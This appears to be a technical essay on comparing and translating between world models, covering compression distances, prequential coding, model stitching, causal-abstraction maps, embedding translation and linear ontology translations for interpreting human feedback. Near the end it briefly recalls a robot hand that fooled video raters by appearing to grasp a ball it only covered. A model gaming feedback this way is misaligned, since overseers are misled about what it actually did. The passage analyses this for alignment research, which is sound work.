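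gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, but the pointer can reach back only 32 kilobytes. If x is longer than that, gzip has lost the start of the first copy by the time it reaches the second. C(xx) is then about 2C(x), and the distance from x to itself is about 1.

*Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005) warned about this problem. Cebrián Ramos (2007), in *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*, measured it on standard test files. With gzip, the distance from a file to itself was at most about 0.1 for short files and jumped to about 0.9 at 32 kilobytes. Because bzip2 works on blocks of 900 kilobytes, it can compare a file with itself only up to 450 kilobytes. Even below that limit, it typically gave distances of 0.2 to 0.3. With PPMZ, a slower compressor that has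 no such limit, the distance was never much above 0.1.

File size can greatly affect how well a compressor classifies files. Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, sorted Android malware into four families by finding the closest of four reference files, one from each family. With bzip2, this was right 29.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the reference files were smaller than 200 kilobytes, it was right 75.4% of the time. The compressor lzma did best on the original files, but bzip2 did best when all the files were small.

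If an agent used gzip to compare two identical one-megabyte world models, it would find them unrelated. Very small models are also a problem, because compressors write whole bytes and so can't detect the 0.43-bit gap between the corridor maps.

### Language models as compressors

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a file of about −log2 P(x) bits, where P(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. For such a model, C(xy) − C(x) is simply the code length of y when the model has x as context:

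L(y|x) = −Σ log2 P(y_i | x, y_1, ..., y_(i−1)).

Someone who has the model and x can decode y from these bits. K(y|x) is therefore at most L(y|x) plus the length of a program that runs the model, which again gives an upper bound.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of text, images and speech. Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. PNG, which is made for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is made for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

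These figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but its parameters take up 14 gigabytes, and including them raises the total to 1,409%. This matters less when we compare two maps using the same language model, because its size adds equally to both totals. But the description lengths still depend on the model's predictions, so the choice of model can determine which map has the shorter description when the totals are close, just as the choice of programming language can.

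A learned compressor can also do badly on unfamiliar data. A small Transformer that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia compressed text to 17% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images. The transition tables of a world model may be equally unfamiliar to a model trained on prose. The language models in these tests also had short windows and could process only a few kilobytes at a time.

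Vitányi and colleagues expected better compressors to give better distances. Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) tested this in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* by using language models to compute the NCD and classifying each item by its nearest neighbours. They found that compression rate alone didn't predict accuracy. The bibliography of *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) lists their 2025 follow-up, subtitled "Better compression yet worse accuracy".

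### Prequential coding

Prequential coding avoids including a network's parameters in the message. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network and training procedure. Alice encodes the first item using the untrained network's prediction. Both then train on that item, and Alice encodes the second item using the new prediction. They repeat this for each remaining item, so Bob ends up with all the data and can produce the trained network himself.

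Take the coin from the start of our discussion, with 20 ones in 100 tosses. After n tosses with k ones, Alice and Bob assign probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next toss being a 1. The first toss takes one bit, and later tosses take fewer on average as the prediction improves. The total is 75.5 bits regardless of the order of the tosses, compared with 78.9 bits for the two-part code.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied the method to MNIST, 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Bob has the pictures, and Alice sends him the labels. Listing the labels directly takes about 199,000 bits, but the prequential code took 4,100 bits. Retraining after every item would be very slow, so in practice the network retrains only after each block of items.

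Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the prequential code contains the description length of the trained network. We can estimate that length by subtracting the bits the data would take under the final network from the length of the prequential code. For the coin, this gives 75.5 − 72.2 = 3.3 bits. Finzi and colleagues use this subtraction but say that it isn't rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of the argument for the prequential regret, which is roughly this difference. The regret is an upper bound on the description length of the parameters, provided we measure that length against the distribution of parameters that training tends to produce.

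All these numbers depend on the training procedure. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that we get an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only after adding the length of the learner. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise treats the result as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

Voita and Titov (2020) introduced description length to probing, as Shaw and colleagues note. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal state, so it is a kind of map from the network's states to human concepts. Two probes may end up equally accurate even though one needed far more examples, and prequential code length reflects that difference.

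### Optimal codes for Transformers

Shaw and colleagues ask whether a network's training objective could have the same kind of guarantee as Kolmogorov complexity. They call a two-part code universal if, for every dataset, its shortest total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant. No program can find this shortest length in general, and a Transformer of fixed size can't represent every program. But they prove that there is a family of codes for Transformer encoders whose shortest total length comes within a constant of this minimum as the number of layers and the context length grow.

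In the proof, most of the network's weights form an interpreter, which reads a program from extra tokens placed before the input. The interpreter adds only a constant number of bits to the network's description, so a network running a 500-bit program takes 500 bits plus that constant to describe.

Shaw and colleagues then prove the same for an objective that ordinary gradient methods can optimize. It encodes each weight only as precisely as necessary and uses fewer bits when the weights cluster around a few shared values.

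They tested this objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the test set had strings of 21 to 40. They trained one network from random weights and started another from weights compiled from a program they had written:

| Starting weights | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
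|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The second network scores much better on the objective, but training didn't find it or anything close. A plain list of the labels would take 100,000 bits, so the first network's description is 28 times as long as the data it is meant to compress. On a much smaller task, copying four binary digits, the best total from random weights was 337 bits, compared with 99 for weights set by hand. On this task, the code's shared values had collapsed into a single cluster.

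If we trained one network for each candidate map and compared their description lengths, we might therefore mostly be measuring how easy each map is to find. In our earlier example, the intended map's description was 7,000 bits longer than the indirect map's, while the failure on parity added about 2.8 million bits.

Better optimisation wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a perfect compressor would produce the same tie with the constant map that we found for unrestricted programs.

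### Scoring a map on simulated histories

To score a map, we first choose which data to encode. We can use M1's tables, as we did for the corridor, or *rollouts*, which are histories from running M1 under a chosen policy. Rollouts suit models that are too large to write out as tables, but rare states may never appear in them. For each candidate map, we then add up the bits needed to encode the map, to encode what happens next given the map, and to tell apart any new states that the map merges.

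The middle term depends on what makes the predictions. Suppose we run the three-state lamp for 3,000 presses and encode only the readings. We compare the natural map, its reversal, which exchanges "off" and "on", and a constant map that sends every state to "on". The predictions could come from M0 or from a learner that uses the same rule as for the coin, with separate counts for each state it can distinguish:

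| What predicts the next reading | Natural map | Reversed map | Constant map |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0, starting from φ(s) | 2,000 | infinite | 3,000 |
| A learner that sees only φ(s) | 2,015 | 2,015 | 2,760 |
| A learner that sees s | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The learner given the new state s compresses best by far, but it doesn't use the map, so its total is the same for every map. The learner given only φ(s) rejects the constant map but can't distinguish the reversed map from the natural one, because it learns what "on" means from the data. Only M0 already associates "on" with particular readings, and it favours the natural map.

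This suggests using M0 for predictions and a learned compressor only for details that M0 doesn't describe, such as which of the merged states the lamp is in. We should also score all maps on the same rollouts with the same compressor, then repeat the comparison with a second compressor to find near-ties. But predictions from M0 still favour a map that treats a faked picture of a diamond as a real one.

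### Why files and weights reveal mostly format

Like the information distance, the NCD doesn't distinguish between maps. It would also depend heavily on how we saved the two models as files, although it would be much easier to compute.

Cebrián Ramos uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Serbian as an example, since people write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. The two versions contain the same words, but a compressor that matches repeated strings detects almost nothing in common. The Latin version was closer to the English text (0.947) than to the Russian one (0.994), although Serbian is much more closely related to Russian.

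Cebrián Ramos then ignored the letters and compared only where each text repeats itself. Correlations between translations of the same text were above 0.17, while those between different texts never exceeded 0.06, even in the same language. This works because a translation keeps the passages in roughly the same order. But the states of a world model have no natural order, so two programs might list the same states in quite different orders.

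Neural networks have the same problem. We can reorder the units in a hidden layer without changing what the network computes, as long as we move their connections with them. If we shuffle two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each, describing both shuffles takes about 17,000 bits, while the million weights between the layers take 16 million bits at two bytes each. The old and new weights are therefore very close in information distance. But the shuffles separate nearly all the numbers that were adjacent, so gzip would find hardly any repeated strings, even if both files fitted in its window.

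Ordinary compressors detect little structure even within one network's weights. When Delétang and colleagues compressed the weights of a Transformer with 38 million parameters, gzip reduced them only to 92.2% of their original size and LZMA2 to 89.1%. A layer trained to translate one network's internal states into another's doesn't depend on the order in which either network's weight file lists its units.

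## Learning the map between neural networks

When M0 and M1 are neural networks, we can train the map instead of searching through candidates. The usual method is stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another with a small trainable layer. Researchers use stitching mainly to measure how similar two networks are, but the trained layer also maps the states of one network to those of the other.

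### Stitching step by step

Take two trained image classifiers, one new and one old.

1. Cut both networks at some layer. Keep the first part of the new network, f, and the last part of the old one, g.
2. Freeze f and g, so that training can't change their weights.
3. Put a trainable layer T between them, usually a linear one, and train it until g(T(f(x))) gives the right label for as many training images x as possible.
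4. Compare the loss of the stitched network on fresh images with the loss of the intact old network.

The stitched network has the same form as U(φ(s)). The first part turns an image into a state of the new model, T turns that into a state of the old model, and g processes that state as the old network would. If g computed a utility, the stitched network would be the translated utility function.

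We can treat the size of T as the length of the map and the extra loss as the residual. The usual loss, measured in bits, is the number of bits needed to encode the correct label using the network's probabilities. Suppose the old network gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 and the stitched network gives it 0.85. The extra loss is then 0.082 bits per image, or about 825 bits for 10,000 images. But this residual covers only the labels, not everything in M1 as the residual in our objective does.

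Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare this way of training T with two others. One trains the stitched network to copy the old network's outputs instead of the true labels. The other trains T only to make T(f(x)) as close as possible to the old network's hidden state for x. They find that training on outputs can be too forgiving, because T can exploit irregularities in how g makes decisions. Matching hidden states can be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect g's output.

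### The bits in a linear layer

A linear layer between widths of 512 and 1,024 has 524,288 weights. Suppose it saves 0.01 bits per label compared with some rival map that takes hardly any bits to state. The number of labels it needs to make up for its own length depends on how we code the weights:

| Code for the weights | Bits for the layer | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits each | 8,388,608 | 839 million |
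| 4 bits each | 2,097,152 | 210 million |
| 99% are zero, the rest take 16 bits each | 126,000 | 12.6 million |

If two layers of this size have losses that differ by 0.01 bits per label, the difference over 50,000 labels is 500 bits. If every layer uses 16 bits per weight, both maps have the same length and only the loss affects the ranking, as with the uniform code for the corridor. With a prior that gives more probable weights shorter codewords, the lengths differ again. An average difference of 0.001 bits per weight comes to 524 bits, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

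We can shorten the map's description by restricting T. A rotation between two spaces of width 768 has 294,528 free parameters, about half as many as an unrestricted linear layer. This restriction may barely increase the loss. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), which translates between the embedding spaces of two separately trained networks, an unrestricted linear map was at most marginally better than a rotation at finding the matching item. Prequential coding avoids encoding the weights, but the description length it gives depends on the training procedure.

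### Stitching networks that represent different things

Lenc and Vedaldi proposed stitching in 2015 to measure how usable one network's representation is for the rest of another, according to *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025). In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak argued that networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail to stitch. They also named the "Anna Karenina" hypothesis, that all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations. *Model Stitching* (2023) reported that stitching worked between layers that should have had little in common, but still defended it as a measure of similarity.

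In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested the idea on networks they knew to represent different things. In the table below, each stitch sits just before the final layer and gets its inputs from the sender's task. The last column shows how well the receiving network does on its own task.

| First part comes from | Last part comes from | Stitched accuracy | Receiver's own accuracy |
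|---|---|---|---|
| A network that classifies plain colours | A network that classifies grey digits | 100% | 99.0% |
| A network that classifies photographs | A network that classifies birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| No network, only clusters of random noise | A network that classifies photographs | 100% | 76.1% |
| A network that classifies photographs with misleading textures | A network that classifies ordinary photographs | 49.2% | 76.1% |

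Neither plain colours nor random noise contains information about the shapes of digits. Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the inputs form well-separated clusters, one for each class, so T only has to move each cluster to a region that the receiver assigns to the right class. Accuracy fell when they added noise to make the clusters overlap more. The failure in the last row doesn't prove that the networks are incompatible, since training may have missed a layer that works.

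In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 0 had to come out as a 1. This also worked, especially in the later layers. With this stitch, an agent whose old goal was to see a 1 would look for a 0. Ten clusters can be paired with ten classes in 10! ways, so naming one pairing takes about 22 bits, a tiny part of the layer's description length. The training labels determine the pairing, so a network's ability to learn a pairing is little evidence that the pairing is right.

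A stitch can preserve the task's output but lose the meaning, even when the labels are correct. Smith and colleagues also trained stitches on pictures in which each digit always had the same background colour. They successfully stitched a first part that had learned to use only colour to a last part that had learned to use only shape. The stitched network is very accurate on such pictures, but if we show it a 7 on the background that always went with 3, it will probably answer 3. This is the same problem as with the indirect map, where the camera and the diamond agree in every training example.

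Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a test that can detect such differences without pictures of this kind. They start with random noise and adjust it until f represents it almost exactly as it represents some training image. Any map that starts from f's state must then give nearly the same output for both. They train T to reproduce the old network's response to the adjusted noise, then test the stitched network on ordinary images. If the old network relies on shape and f ignores it, the adjusted noise will usually lack the right shape, and T will learn the wrong responses. The test separated networks that used different cues but that ordinary stitching had rated as similar. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs also turned out to be less similar to ordinary ones than earlier work suggested.

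### Flexible maps fit almost any algorithm

A more flexible layer lowers the loss but makes success less informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies maps from a network's hidden states to the variables of a simple algorithm. We can treat the algorithm as the old model. In one task, the network completes a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm uses a single yes-or-no variable to record whether the giver is the person named first, then outputs the other name.

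To test a map, they run the network on one sentence and replace the part of its state that supposedly holds this variable with the same part of its state from a run on another sentence. The map passes if the network's answer changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. This test is stricter than stitching because the map has to get the effects of interventions right.

They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. Each layer must keep all the information about the input and, for each possible answer, have some state that leads to it. The possible inputs must be countable, and the network must have enough room to compute the algorithm's variables in order. Roughly speaking, the map can then recover the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose a state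 that makes the network give that answer. The map therefore computes the answer itself, much as the residual program did when the map was constant.

In practice, a map can pass the tests even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and found maps that passed every test on models with random weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until about step 3,000. Simpler maps succeeded later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end.

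A penalty on the map's complexity would therefore separate the trained model from the random one, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how large the penalty should be. They mention description-length probes as one earlier attempt. Measuring both terms in bits does set the penalty's relative size, but as our linear layer showed, that size depends on the code for the weights and the number of examples.

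The flexible maps had two limits. For an algorithm that copies its first input, no map did much better than 50% on a small network, probably because even the most flexible map was too small. A map that had learned the mango task also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new cases therefore reveals some maps that fit only the training data, but it can't reveal a map that fails only in cases we never test.

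Allowing only linear maps doesn't solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable we are looking for. In one experiment, a somewhat more expressive map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A linear map may also miss the intended variable if the network stores it non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in non-linear, onion-like layers, though it reports no known example of non-linear storage in a large pretrained language model.

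### Translating embeddings without paired data

Stitching requires knowing which states of the two networks correspond, or at least which labels they should lead to. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that requires neither. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and two models give the same text completely different vectors. Vec2vec learns to translate between two models using a million vectors from each, all computed from different texts.

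It trains translators in both directions through a shared intermediate space. It also trains other networks to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and trains the translators to produce vectors that those networks misclassify. Translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original, like the round trip through de Blanc's φ and φ⁻¹. The translation must also preserve how similar each pair of vectors is. In an ablation on one pair of models, removing either of these last two requirements reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

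Jha and colleagues measured how often the translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others. For texts like those in training, this happened 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the models. For medical records, the range was 1% to 100%. In the worst direction, from a model called GTR to one called E5, the results were:

| | Familiar texts | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
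| Average cosine similarity to the correct vector | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Correct vector is the closest | 84% | 1% |

Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, barely changed. A baseline that never found the correct vector also scored 0.83 on the familiar texts. The translated records had lost most of their meaning too. Only 9% of them had a correct medical description among the ten closest, compared with 97% when E5 embedded the records itself. An agent that checked its map only by average similarity wouldn't notice that the map had stopped working.

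*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) gets equal or better alignment with a linear map. The method sorts each model's vectors into clusters, then pairs clusters across the models so that the similarities among one model's clusters match those among the other's. It then fits a rotation to the pairs and improves it by repeatedly matching each translated vector to its nearest neighbours. It needs about 60,000 vectors instead of two million. Because it uses only relations within each space, it meets de Blanc's requirement that labels shouldn't matter. It would fail as his criterion does if the clusters had an exact mirror symmetry.

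Dar's result also shows that counting weights can greatly overstate the complexity of a map. At 16 bits per free number, a rotation of width 768 takes about 4.7 million bits. But a short program can compute this rotation from the two sets of vectors. If the two models can supply the vectors, then by the chain rule the map's total exceeds the minimum by only about the length of that program, perhaps some tens of thousands of bits. The rotation's size is therefore no reason to reject it, but this doesn't show that the rotation is right, because the constant map also comes close to the minimum.

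### Whether representations converge

Jha and colleagues explain their success with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. If that is right, maps between future models might be short and easy to find.

The evidence that networks converge as they grow depends on the measure. Local measures list the inputs that each network treats as most similar to a given input, then count how many are on both lists. Global measures compare the whole pattern of similarities or distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected both kinds for the scores that larger networks get by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), local agreement still grew with size after this correction,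 but the trend in the global measures largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend, because it takes the highest score over many pairs of layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

A rotation preserves every distance, so it can match two networks exactly only if all distances are the same in both. If only the neighbours are the same, the map needs further corrections, which add bits to its length.

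Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used a global measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1, and found 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Among the trained models, the similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the models produce an answer. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. An agent also needs its models to agree about the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this agreement as largely unexplored.

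### Linear ontology translations

A linear map between networks resembles the translation from richer features to a person's own that Lang and Forré use to interpret human feedback. Let h(x) be the strengths of the person's features in outcome x, and r(x) the strengths of the richer ones. For each example o that the person sees, let h'(o) and r'(o) be what the person believes these strengths to be. A linear ontology translation is a matrix W with

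W r(x) = h(x) for every outcome x, and W r'(o) = h'(o) for every example o.

If W exists, the richer features can also express any values the person might have. A reward of R for the person's features scores every outcome and example the same as a reward of WᵀR for the richer features, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.

W exists exactly when every linear relation among the richer vectors also holds among the person's vectors. For example, suppose the person's feature is whether exactly one of two lamps is lit, and the richer features are "A is lit" and "B is lit". The richer vector for both lamps, (1, 1), is the sum of the vectors for each lamp alone, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The person's feature is 1 for each lamp alone but 0 for both, and 1 + 1 is not 0, so no W exists. If we add a third richer feature, "both are lit", then A + B − 2 × both equals the person's feature in every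 case.

The same W must also work for beliefs. Lang and Forré recall an experiment in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching a video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. Let the richer features be "the hand holds the ball" and "the hand covers the ball on screen". When a person is fooled, the outcome is (0, 1), but the person believes (1, 1). If the person cares only about holding, W can return the first number, which is 0 for the outcome and 1 for the belief. If we had mistakenly recorded the belief as (0, 1), W would have to map the same vector to both 0 and 1.

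Lang and Forré suggest building the richer features from a large pretrained network. They note that sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting language models, already map internal states linearly to features that people can understand. With more features, some W is more likely to exist, but learning it requires more feedback. To determine the rewards of 1,024 features that can vary independently, we need at least 1,024 examples.
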